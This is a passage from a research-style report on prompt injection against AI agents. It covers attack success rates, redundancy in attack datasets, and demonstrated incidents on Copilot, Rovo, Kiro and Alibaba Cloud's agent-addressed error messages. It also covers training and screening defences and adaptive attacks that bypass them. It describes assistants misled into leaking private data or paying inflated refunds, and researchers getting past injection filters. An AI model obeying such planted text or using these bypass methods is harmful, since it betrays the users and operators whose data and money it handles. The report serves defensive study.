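| Computer use | 0.07% / 0.07% | 2.50% / 1.93% | 0.18% / 0.18% | 2.25% / 1.46% |
| Browser use | 2.64% / 0% | 6.04% / 0.09% | 2.09% / 0% | 0.28% / 0% |

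The July card reported much lower attack success rates for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8. With reasoning on and no safeguards, the rate fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% in computer use and from 31.5% to 3.70% in browser use. A model can score well on one benchmark and still be vulnerable in other settings. Mythos 5 was among the best models on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, but attackers succeeded in 29.7% of browser attempts against it.

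By September, the earlier Shade's success rate against Opus 5 in the coding test had risen from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success had risen from 13 to 27 out of 40. The main cause seems to be a safeguard against a different danger, the use of the model for hacking. When a filter flags a request that might help with hacking, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Opus 4.8 is much easier to mislead than Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. The September tests were the first to include this substitution. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the answers for Opus 5 and 95% of those for Fable 5.1.

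Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 of the coding requests, and 2,826 in the test with the stronger Shade. No attack succeeded in either set. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in the second test, so nearly nine in ten of the attempts that reached it must have worked. Fable 5.1's zeros need some caution because the filter sent it the attacks that looked least like hacking. Attacks that looked more like hacking might have done better against Fable 5.1 too. The combined rate is the relevant one for an operator, since users get whichever model the filter selects.

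The stronger Shade found at least one working attack in 38 to 40 of the 40 scenarios for every model except Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, where the count was 36. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker practised on the same scenarios it then faced. A stranger wouldn't have that advantage. But the rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios entirely because the attacker was better, so a low rate partly reflects the attacker's skill.

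Gray Swan also found that earlier runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used reasoning, because a default setting had changed. In computer use, Opus 5's figure without reasoning rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% in the corrected September results. The September tests also included the substitute model, but it answered few computer-use requests for Fable 5.1, so the correction probably explains most of the change for Opus 5. The July figure doesn't apply to operators who turn reasoning off to save money.

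### Many attacks or one attack repeated

A large collection of attacks can contain only a few kinds, because changing an attack's topic, wording or channel creates a new entry. Damianakis and Psounis combined 20 public datasets and removed exact duplicates, which left 444,498 attack instructions. They sorted thousands of these using their taxonomy, PIAtlas, which has six classes based on how the text is built to mislead the model. Most attacks combined several techniques, but the techniques came from only a few of the six classes.

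The Gray Swan competition had the same problem. Its organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, so reworded versions remained. When they compared the successful attacks by meaning, they found a group of 63 almost identical ones, all written by one person. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Near-copies make a result look more certain than it is. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If n attacks fall into groups of g, and r measures how closely the results within a group agree (0 for not at all, 1 for completely), then

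effective n = n / [1 + (g − 1) × r]

Suppose a vendor tries 1,000 attacks, made up of 50 ideas in 20 wordings each, and r is 0.5. The effective number of attacks is about 95. If every attack fails, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 3.9%, compared with 0.4% for 1,000 unrelated attacks.

Repetition among attacks can also weaken training. Developers often harden an agent by collecting successful attacks and training the model to resist them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment on this by researchers at universities in Canada (Waterloo), China (Zhejiang) and Sweden (KTH). PIAtlas, a separate project from the University of Southern California, also deals with the gap between the number of attacks and their variety.

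The researchers ran two published attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. Against the most successful attack, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11 (27.5%).

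Forty tasks is a small sample, and the Wilson intervals for the two rates (33% to 63% and 16% to 43%) overlap. The researchers also chose tasks where simple attacks already worked on the unprotected model, so neither rate describes ordinary use. But the defence was weaker with the larger collection in three of the four set-ups they tried, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance.

They attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it, and the tools' checks for variety measure differences in wording, so the model learns to resist many versions of a few tricks. Their system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives extra credit for techniques it hasn't found before. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded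 less than 0.5% of the time against agents trained this way. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

A vendor that claims to have tested thousands of attacks should also report how many different techniques those attacks used, and preferably a success rate for each technique. Even a varied public benchmark may not match what attackers do. Damianakis and Psounis found that common agent benchmarks cover only part of the range of attacks, and that entrants in LLMail-Inject, a public contest in attacking an email assistant, favoured the classes of attack that are rarest in those benchmarks. Only about 2% of the distinct entries in that contest and one other succeeded, so a random sample of entries would mostly measure how a model handles attacks that had already failed.

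## What incidents in real systems show

Most of the results so far come from tests that researchers built. Reports about products in everyday use come in three kinds, which prove different things. The first is a demonstration, in which researchers make a live product misbehave and tell the provider. In the second, someone finds that a stranger has already put text addressed to AI models into circulation for their own reasons. The third is a confirmed harm, in which a victim lost data or money, or was denied a fair decision, because a model followed such text.

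Researchers have published many demonstrations, including at least four on Microsoft's Copilot-branded products between June 2025 and December 2026. There is also good evidence that people circulate text meant to influence AI models, though nobody has counted it well. None of the cases below has a confirmed victim.

### Demonstrations on live products

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security got it to send private data to an outside server after it read an email from a stranger (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). The team has since joined Cato Networks, where Simonovich (2026) presented three more attacks of this kind on Copilot in *ReLeak*.

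In August 2026, researchers also published flaws in Atlassian's Rovo, an assistant that searches a company's projects and connected services, and in Amazon's Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent.

| Flaw | How the text got in | What the user had to do | What could leak | Provider's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | An email | Ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email | Anything in Copilot's context | Before publication in June 2025 |
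| ReLeak (Copilot) | An email | The same | Data the employee could access | September 17, November 11 and November 15, 2026 |
| RovoBlast (Rovo) | A link | Click it while signed in | Data the user could access | July 8, 2026 |
| A separate Rovo flaw | A document | Let Rovo process it | Data the user could access | None confirmed; still open on August 5, 2026 |
| Kiro | A coding project | Open the project in a particular way, then send any message | Private data on the user's computer | January 15, 2026 |

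Researchers call EchoLeak and ReLeak "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. But someone has to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email, and the sender can't control when that happens. The demonstration proves that the theft was possible, but Ravia gives no success rate, reporting only that the email came up for questions on various topics.

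Ravia traces EchoLeak to what the team calls an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside an organisation causes a model to use the organisation's internal data without the user's consent. Copilot, working with an employee's permissions, read a stranger's email in the same context as company files that the stranger had no right to read. The researchers got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its several restrictions on links and images. As far as they knew, no setting available to customers would have helped. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and withheld the details until Microsoft had dealt with it.

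By 2026 Copilot could do more, which gave the same team new ways to get data out. The ReLeak attacks used images that Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched, documents that Copilot created, and the code interpreter, a closed environment where Copilot runs small programs. According to Antipov's (2026) Russian news report on the tests, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), the data in the document attack left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. An employee who watched the whole chat could therefore have missed it. Microsoft promises in its documentation that the code interpreter has no network traffic in either direction, so a careful customer might have concluded that data could not get out that way.

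Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20. Going by those dates, Microsoft took between 87 and 109 days to fix the last of them, the one that used Bing. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Providers usually fix such flaws by limiting outgoing data. This doesn't make the model harder to mislead, so they have to check whether each new feature could let data out.

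In RovoBlast, a link filled in Rovo's chat box, so the outsider's text arrived as the user's own message and had more authority than text in an email. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Rovo gave no warning and asked for no confirmation. Rovo's own web research agent could then send the data out. Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, compares it in *RovoBlast* with Reprompt, which the company had found in Copilot in January 2026. Training a model to distrust tool output can't prevent this, because the text reaches the model as a user message. The product has to stop links from submitting messages for the user.

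The Hacker News (2026) reports that Atlassian fixed RovoBlast on its own servers and that the people who found it checked the fix. A separate flaw involves documents written by outsiders. Companies that use Rovo should ask Atlassian whether this one has been fixed, and assume it hasn't until they get an answer.

The Kiro flaw required more from the user, who had to open a stranger's project through a file that came with it. Any message to the agent could then trigger the attack, even one unrelated to the planted text. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports that the security company Mindgard reproduced the attack whether or not the user had marked the project as trusted. Amazon says it fixed the flaw shortly after hearing of it, seven months before the details came out. The flaw has no number in CVE, the public catalogue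 of software flaws, so a company that uses the catalogue to decide what to update could have missed it. Because Kiro runs on the user's computer, an old copy stays vulnerable until someone updates it.

Varonis also demonstrated lasting influence on a commercial product, Microsoft Copilot. Its CoSnitch attack combined crafted links with planted memories, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Microsoft has since patched Copilot against the attack.

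The companies that found these flaws sell security products and benefit from alarming reports, but the providers' responses leave little doubt that the fixed flaws were real. Microsoft patched its flaws, Amazon confirmed its fix to The Hacker News, and Bugcrowd, a service that handles reports of flaws, has a record of Atlassian's repair. There is less independent support for the finders' descriptions of how much damage an attacker could have done.

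None of these attacks needed control over how the model was served, and the attackers couldn't prevent the provider from ending them. Microsoft and Atlassian changed their own servers, which stopped the attacks for every customer without requiring them to install anything.

### The Alibaba Cloud error messages

Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing company, offers a command-line tool that developers use by typing commands or by having an AI agent run them. In early December 2026, a developer posting as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX reported that the tool had started returning instructions addressed to the agent. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives a full account.

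The trouble began after about an hour of normal use. Requests to the company's computing, database, billing and identity services failed, while one route to stored files kept working. In place of the normal answer, some requests returned 7,153 bytes of English text that asked the agent to send back:

- the user's login name and the email address attached to their code
- the computer's public internet address and, if it was a rented machine, its provider and region
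- the agent's name and model
- the address of the project's code
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools

The developer's requests didn't require any of this. The last item could include an operator's system prompt, which the operator may well want to keep private.

To check whether someone had tampered with the tool or the connection, the developer repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, a digital proof of identity. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's address, and the developer's computer had no extra certificate that would have let a third party rewrite the traffic. The text also appeared outside the official tool, but only when the request carried that tool's exact identifying label. When the label was slightly different, the service returned ordinary errors.

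These checks pointed to the service itself, although they came from one person's computer and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result. The company then acknowledged the messages in a statement on the social network Weibo on December 2. It said that frequent requests from a user's agent had triggered a rule against automated abuse, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the agent's environment. According to the company, this was meant to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and it would use the details only for security. It promised to take such measures in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

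The company blamed a high rate of requests, but that doesn't explain why the developer could get the text with a single request that carried the tool's label. The earlier hour of heavy use may have changed something in the developer's account or set-up, though nobody has established this.

The developer sent none of the information, and there is no sign that any other agent did. The company hasn't disclosed whether it received any. The case shows that a service put instructions for agents in its replies, but not that those instructions influenced a model.

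Alibaba Cloud counts as an outsider here because it neither ran the agent nor gave it tasks. But it was also a supplier whose official tool the developer had chosen to use, so a filter that trusts known suppliers would have let its text through. The certificate proved where the text came from, but not that the agent should obey it. Operators who list their system's inputs should include error messages as well as successful replies. They should also expect that established companies, and not only criminals, may write instructions for other people's agents, as Alibaba Cloud did for a purpose it considered legitimate.

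### Hidden text in job applications

Some job applicants have tried to influence the software that screens them by putting instructions to AI models in their CVs. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, a 2025 workshop paper by Akdemir and Levy of the job site Indeed, includes 13 examples from real CVs, all asking for a favourable assessment. In every case the researchers identified, the applicant had formatted the text so that a human recruiter wouldn't notice it. Many of the phrases had circulated online as tips for beating automated screening.

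If the text works, the employer may interview a weaker applicant instead of a better one. A limit on outgoing data can't prevent that, because nobody is stealing data and the system is supposed to produce the rating.

The job site Indeed was considering using language models to rate how well a CV meets each of a job's criteria, from 0 for no evidence to 4. Akdemir and Levy used 1,564 pairs of a job and an applicant, which gave 16,110 ratings. Without any planted text, about a third of the ratings were 0. The researchers then planted text in the same CVs and counted an attack as successful if it significantly reduced the share of zeros. They tried ten texts on five OpenAI models with 24 arrangements of prompts and defences, for a total of 1,200 experiments.

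The reasoning model o4-mini resisted all ten texts without extra protection. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini resisted them all only with added warnings and a defence designed for the task. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But the ten texts were fixed in advance, so the test didn't cover an applicant who keeps rewording a CV until it works.

The 13 examples show that applicants try this, but not how many do or whether it has ever got anyone an interview. An employer can investigate both by extracting all the text from its stored CVs and comparing it with what a recruiter sees on the page. Where the two differ, it can remove the extra text and rate the CV again.

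### Counts of injection attempts

Check Point's AI Security Report for 2026 found that detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of all the prompts the company observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). That implies a rate of about 0.2% in March. Check Point sells protection against attacks, so it has a commercial interest in high numbers.

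Check Point's figure counts detections, and a detector also flags harmless text. When attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections, so we would need Check Point's error rates to work out how many of its detections were attacks.

False alarms alone can't easily explain the rise, because their number would have stayed roughly the same if the detector and the kind of traffic hadn't changed. Attackers may have become more active, or Check Point may have changed its detector or gained customers whose agents read more outside text. A rise over two months isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

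The share of prompts that contain planted text also differs from the share of web pages that do, because text on a page read by a thousand agents can appear in a thousand prompts, while text on a page that no agent opens appears in none. Detecting planted text also doesn't mean that a model obeyed it. An operator can get a more useful number by running a detector on the system's own logs, having a person check a sample of both flagged and unflagged text, and counting the distinct sources of the real injections.

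### Confirmed harm

The evidence that nobody suffered a loss is stronger for some of these cases than for others. For EchoLeak, Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Microsoft runs Copilot, so it could check its own records for traces of an attack. For ReLeak, Antipov reports only that, as of December 3, Cato knew of no victims or real attacks. Faisal's introduction attributes this assurance to Microsoft, but the article itself attributes it to Cato, which doesn't run Copilot and might not have heard of an attack. For Rovo, PointGuard AI, which sells AI security, notes in *RovoBlast Turns Enterprise AI Search Into Data Exfiltration* that nobody had publicly confirmed an attack on a real customer.

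Victims might not notice such an attack. Mascellino reports that RovoBlast's trail in the logs looked like ordinary research. In two of the ReLeak attacks, the data passed through Microsoft's servers on its way out, and the email that started the attack could sit unread in the inbox. A company whose secrets later reached a competitor would have little reason to suspect that email. The lack of known victims could mean that such attacks are rare, or that nobody has traced a loss back to one.

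These cases also can't show how common losses are, because the researchers were looking for flaws rather than victims. Estimating that would require checking a large number of data thefts to see how many began with text that a model had read.

The record supports treating an assistant that reads outside mail and can send data out as exposed, even if it comes from a major provider. Researchers got private data out of Copilot this way in 2025, and again in 2026 after Microsoft had fixed the earlier flaw. Operators shouldn't wait for a confirmed victim before acting on such demonstrations. However, the record doesn't support an estimate of expected losses, and operators should ask any vendor who offers one how many actual victims it is based on.

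Operators can also log everything that reaches the model, every tool call and every outgoing request, so that they can later check whether they were victims themselves. These logs need as much protection as the private data they contain. Customers learned the details of EchoLeak about five months after Aim reported it to Microsoft, and those of ReLeak between three and a half and just over four months after Cato's reports. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days could have checked only the last month before each disclosure.

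## Defences in the model and on its inputs

Limits on outgoing data take effect only after an attacker has misled the model. Three other defences act earlier. Developers can train a model to rank the texts it reads, a harness can mark outside text so the model recognises it, and a separate detector can screen text before it reaches the model.

### Training a model to rank its inputs

OpenAI's ranking of roles began as a research proposal. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that attackers could hijack models because the models gave a developer's instructions and a stranger's text the same priority. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples where lower-ranked instructions either fitted the higher-ranked ones or conflicted with them. To make the examples that fitted, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and spread the pieces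 over different roles. They trained the model to answer these as if the whole request had come from the highest-ranked role. When the instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

Web browsing needed separate training data, so the researchers trained a second model to insert instructions into search results and rewarded it for confusing the first model. They then trained the first model to give the answer it would have given to the results without those instructions.

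Robustness improved by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Simply describing the ranking in the system prompt worked far less well. The trained model also refused harmless requests more often in two tests built to resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

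OpenAI described a later form of this training in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a rule about sets. Let B be the set of all possible responses. Going down from the system message to tool output, let C be the responses that the next role's instructions allow. At each step,

B becomes B ∩ C if the two sets overlap; otherwise B stays as it is.

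The model should therefore follow an instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-priority one. Taken literally, this rule would let an email add any task that no higher-priority instruction forbids, so an operator still needs the separate rule in OpenAI's Model Spec that tool output has no authority by default.

Each training task pairs a high-ranked rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, with a short program that checks whether a reply obeys it. An attacking model tests messages that conflict with the rule on the model being trained and revises them based on the program's results. The model being trained then earns a reward whenever its reply passes the check. Some tasks reward it for answering harmless requests that look forbidden. Leaving these tasks out lowered the average helpfulness score on safety tests from 0.773 to 0.613.

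Training GPT-5 Mini this way raised its average robustness over 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The share of attacks it resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of agent injections, but only from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. The model also did slightly worse in chat comparisons, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 dropped from 71% to 66%.

The researchers also paid 127 people to try to make the models break the rules in these tasks, with bounties for success. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). Adding a second model to check each reply lowered the success rate to 7.1%. These people were attacking high-ranked rules and could refine their text after each failure, so the rates don't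 apply to attacks through a stranger's email. An automated attacker that trained against the finished model kept improving, which suggests that more effort would have led to success in more tasks.

Other researchers have found gaps in this training. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, report that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contain no conflicts between two goals. This looks like a significant omission, because an injected instruction often brings its own goal. Adding such examples improved two open models on tasks they hadn't trained on. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the labels are also limited, because developers fix the roles during training, which leaves only a few levels. A message from a colleague and a page from an unknown website may both be labelled as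 tool output.

### SecAlign and its successors

SecAlign, published in 2025, is an open training recipe that deals only with outside text. The harness puts that text in its own message type, and a filter removes any copies of the model's special markers so the text can't pass for a new message from someone else.

The training examples start from ordinary pairs of an instruction and some material, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. The software inserts an unrelated question into the material. A good answer gives the recipe, and a bad one answers the planted question. Training then tries to increase

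log [ π(good | attacked) / π₀(good | attacked) ] − log [ π(bad | attacked) / π₀(bad | attacked) ]

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and "attacked" stands for the input with the planted question. Comparing the two models at every step keeps the new one from drifting too far from the old.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that the recipe could leave an agent unable to do most of its tasks. Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark without the defence and 6.2% with it. None of the benchmark's attacks worked on the defended model, but attacks also fail when an agent doesn't call any tools. In training, the planted questions had nearly always come at the end of the material, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent's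 context is often the user's request.

Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted questions at the beginning and uses the original model's own answers as training examples. After this training, the same Llama model completed 84.5% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model. The jump in completed tasks is specific to that model, as the share fell slightly on Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open model, from 89.7% to 87.6%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence fails against strong adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it.

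Two successors from 2026 try to fix that. One starts from the fact that a misled model often does both jobs, answering the user and then obeying the planted instruction, and SecAlign can't mark such an answer as simply good or bad. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, let the model in training answer the attacked input and then score every token of the answer separately:

score = log π₀(token | clean) − log π(token | attacked)

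The "clean" input is the same input without the planted text. Tokens that result from following the planted instruction get low scores, because the original model would rarely produce them from the clean input.

PISmith, the tool that trains a new attacking model for each target, had ten tries per example against Qwen3.6-27B. It succeeded on 94.0% of examples when the model was defended with Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% with SecOPD. The gap was much smaller for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which succeeded 5.5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 4.7% against SecOPD.

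The average score on seven tests of usefulness stayed at 88.1%, but an average can hide new kinds of error. Peng and colleagues read 46 mathematics problems that only the undefended model had solved. The defended model had reasoned wrongly in four of them, but in 20 it had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer. The defended model also reasons as though no injection were present, so a monitor that reads its reasoning could lose a warning sign.

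The other successor changes what the model is compared with. In SecAlign's formula, π₀ describes how the original model behaves when attacked, and the original model falls for attacks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, use its behaviour on the clean input instead:

log [ π(good | attacked) / π₀(good | clean) ] − log [ π(bad | attacked) / π₀(bad | clean) ]

The change gives more weight to the examples where the planted text had most affected the original model.

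They also made the training attacks stronger. For each example, an attacking model had 240 tries at misleading the current version of the model being trained, and the most successful text went into training. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a small model. They then reused the attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

An adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 78.8% of AgentDojo tasks against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO, which caused no noticeable loss of usefulness. The 8.8% represents seven successes in 80 cases, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4% to 17%. On DTaP-Bench, a set of harder agent tasks with fixed attacks, the success rate fell from 45.9% to 7.6%, though it was 12.3% when the planted instruction closely resembled the user's task.

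SecOPD and SecPO rely on the harness to label outside text correctly. If a harness moves outside text into a user message, as He and colleagues found with delegated and scheduled tasks, these methods do not train the model to resist that text.

### Marking outside text

An operator who rents a model can't retrain it but can mark the text that goes into its context. The best-known method is Spotlighting, from 2024. As Munirathinam describes it, the harness puts delimiters around outside text or makes a simple change to its form, so that the model can distinguish it from trusted instructions. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text.

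Marking takes little effort and seems to do little harm to ordinary work. *Beyond Instruction Override* reports that agents completed 95.3% of harmless tasks with no defence, 98.7% with Spotlighting and 98.5% with the user's request repeated. However, nothing forces the model to treat the marked passage differently. The model is only told what the marks mean, whereas SecAlign uses thousands of examples to train it on its message type.

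Guo and colleagues found that such additions can also stop being worthwhile as models improve. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction helped the original GPT-5 Mini and only slightly reduced its capability. After they trained the model on conflicting instructions, basic additions made it little more robust and reduced its capability further, and some reduced both. An operator who adds marking should therefore test the model with and without it, and repeat the test when the model changes.

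### Screening inputs with a detector

A detector is usually a small model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It reads each incoming document and blocks or flags anything that looks like an injection. Operators can put a detector in front of any model, including one they rent.

Detectors do best on blatant attacks. Munirathinam tested a set of hand-written patterns from his own open-source tool on three public benchmarks. The patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly tried to override the model's instructions but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect ones.

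Defences that catch more attacks tend to raise more false alarms. In a set of 339 harmless texts, adding a detector that compares the wording of incoming text with known attacks raised the share flagged from 0.9% to 3.8%. These texts deliberately use words common in attacks, so ordinary mail should trigger fewer false alarms, though a security team's mail might not.

A detector may also score well because of the data its maker tested it on. Another of Munirathinam's detectors, which looks for abrupt changes in writing style, scored perfectly on a synthetic test he built. On 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained planted text, it caught none of the planted texts. Together with the wording comparison and the hand-written patterns, it caught 73% of them. These are small tests by one developer, but an operator can easily try a detector on documents its maker has never seen.

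Some products remove the suspicious passage and let the rest through. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, one such filter, DRIFT's isolator, completely removed 53% to 60% of the planted texts it examined. It also cut legitimate content in 1.1% to 4.8% of runs, so an invoice might lose a line without the user being told.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

The main objection to all three defences is that developers usually tested them on attacks written before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

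The automated attacks all use software that repeatedly proposes a text, measures how well it works and uses the result to improve the next one. They got past three detectors over 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which real products may not reveal. But secrecy gave little protection to another defence, MELON, which compares two runs of the agent, one of them with a dummy task that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew about it.

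Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human entrants. On a selected set of scenarios, the entrants' attacks collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

A second study from 2025, *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues), assumed much more access. It used the models' weights and the full text of the context to attack SecAlign and StruQ, an earlier defence of the same type. An older method that also uses the weights had almost always failed against SecAlign, but the new one succeeded 57% of the time on a Llama 3 model and 75% on a Mistral model. Pandya and colleagues say it is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker has the full context. An outsider also lacks the weights of closed models such as Claude or GPT, so these rates are better read as a warning about open models and about how much a fixed test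 can miss.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Did the attacker need the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | About 1% | Over 95% | No |
| Prompt sandwiching | About 1% | Over 95% | No |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% | No |
| SecAlign | Near 0% | 57% and 75% on two models | Yes |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | No |
| SecPO | 0% | 8.8% | No |

The tests used different models, tasks and numbers of attempts, so the table doesn't rank the defences. For most of them, the result on fixed attacks didn't indicate how well an adaptive attacker could do.

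An attacker without the weights can still have advantages that a typical outsider lacks. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their attackers could also try a text and see the result. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant gets little or no feedback and can't send 800 versions unnoticed, but anyone with an account on the same product could test versions there first.

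The two 2026 results at the bottom of the table are a real improvement, and Nasr and colleagues had anticipated how it might happen. They noted that image-recognition models had become meaningfully more robust when developers trained them on attacks that were continually optimised against the current model, while training on a fixed set of attacks had never held up. SecPO and OpenAI's recent training both use continually optimised attacks. Lower attack success rates also appear in the 2026 system cards, such as 1.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Fable 5.1, though an attacker with more practice did far better in Anthropic's coding tests.

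These tests have so far used automated attackers against SecPO and SecOPD, but human attackers did better than automated ones in the 2025 competition. Peng and colleagues expect that better attacks may break their model. A buyer comparing such products should ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked, how many attempts they had and whether any were human.

### False information without an instruction

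All of this training and screening targets instructions. *Beyond Instruction Override*, a benchmark that Amazon researchers published in November 2026, tests what happens when planted text tampers with the user's task instead of adding a new one. The benchmark counts text as an injection if the text is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make, whether or not it reads like a command.

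The benchmark has 90 cases, set in office work, software maintenance and an online marketplace. The attacker is an ordinary participant, such as a supplier or a buyer, and can write only where that person normally could. In one case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence is meant to make the agent refund $1,074.99 instead.

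The researchers wrote different texts for the same overpayment. Some ask outright for the higher sum. Others misstate the refund policy, the consequences of paying less, the amounts the system can handle, what the displayed figure includes or what the platform has authorised. Across all the cases, they wrote 1,343 texts with a single false reason and 90 that combined several.

With no added defence, the attacks succeeded 11.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12.9% against GLM-5, 17.4% against Kimi K2.5, 20.6% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 23.2% against DeepSeek V3.1. The next table gives averages over the five models for the defences that act on the model's input.

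| Defence | All attacks | Asks for the outcome outright | Misexplains a figure | Misstates the current facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 12.7% | 11.5% | 18.9% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 10.4% | 6.3% | 7.4% | 15.8% |
| DRIFT's isolator | 6.6% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% |

Spotlighting made no difference to false statements of fact, because it tells the model that the buyer's text is data, and a false figure is still data. The isolator was the best of the three defences but was also weak against false statements. In a closer look at GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed about 80% of the texts that asked for the outcome, but only about 30% of those that misexplained a figure or misstated the facts. The gap remained when the researchers reworded the texts to make them harder to detect.

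Restricting the agent's tools with Progent hardly helped either. It left the attack success rate at 15.4%, because an inflated refund uses the same tool as a correct one. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, cut the rate to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of harmless tasks.

The benchmark didn't test SecAlign or its successors. SecPO's low rate on instructions that resembled the user's task is encouraging, but its training used planted instructions, so it may not resist a false figure.

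In about 99% of the cases where GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly resisted the planted text, they pointed to the source the user had named. Operators can use this by stating in the system prompt which record is authoritative for a refund, a bank account number or an access level. The same models may do worse in practice, because every request in the benchmark named such a source and everyday requests often don't.

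Naming a source doesn't help when that source is lying. If the user asks only why the buyer wants a refund, the buyer's false claim of damage is ordinary misinformation, which the benchmark leaves out.

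## Defences that limit what a misled model can do

A false figure in an email gets past training and screening because it contains no instruction to detect. An operator can therefore assume that some text will mislead the model and limit what the model can then do. How much effort to put into these limits depends partly on whether developers can ever eliminate injection.

### Elimination or containment

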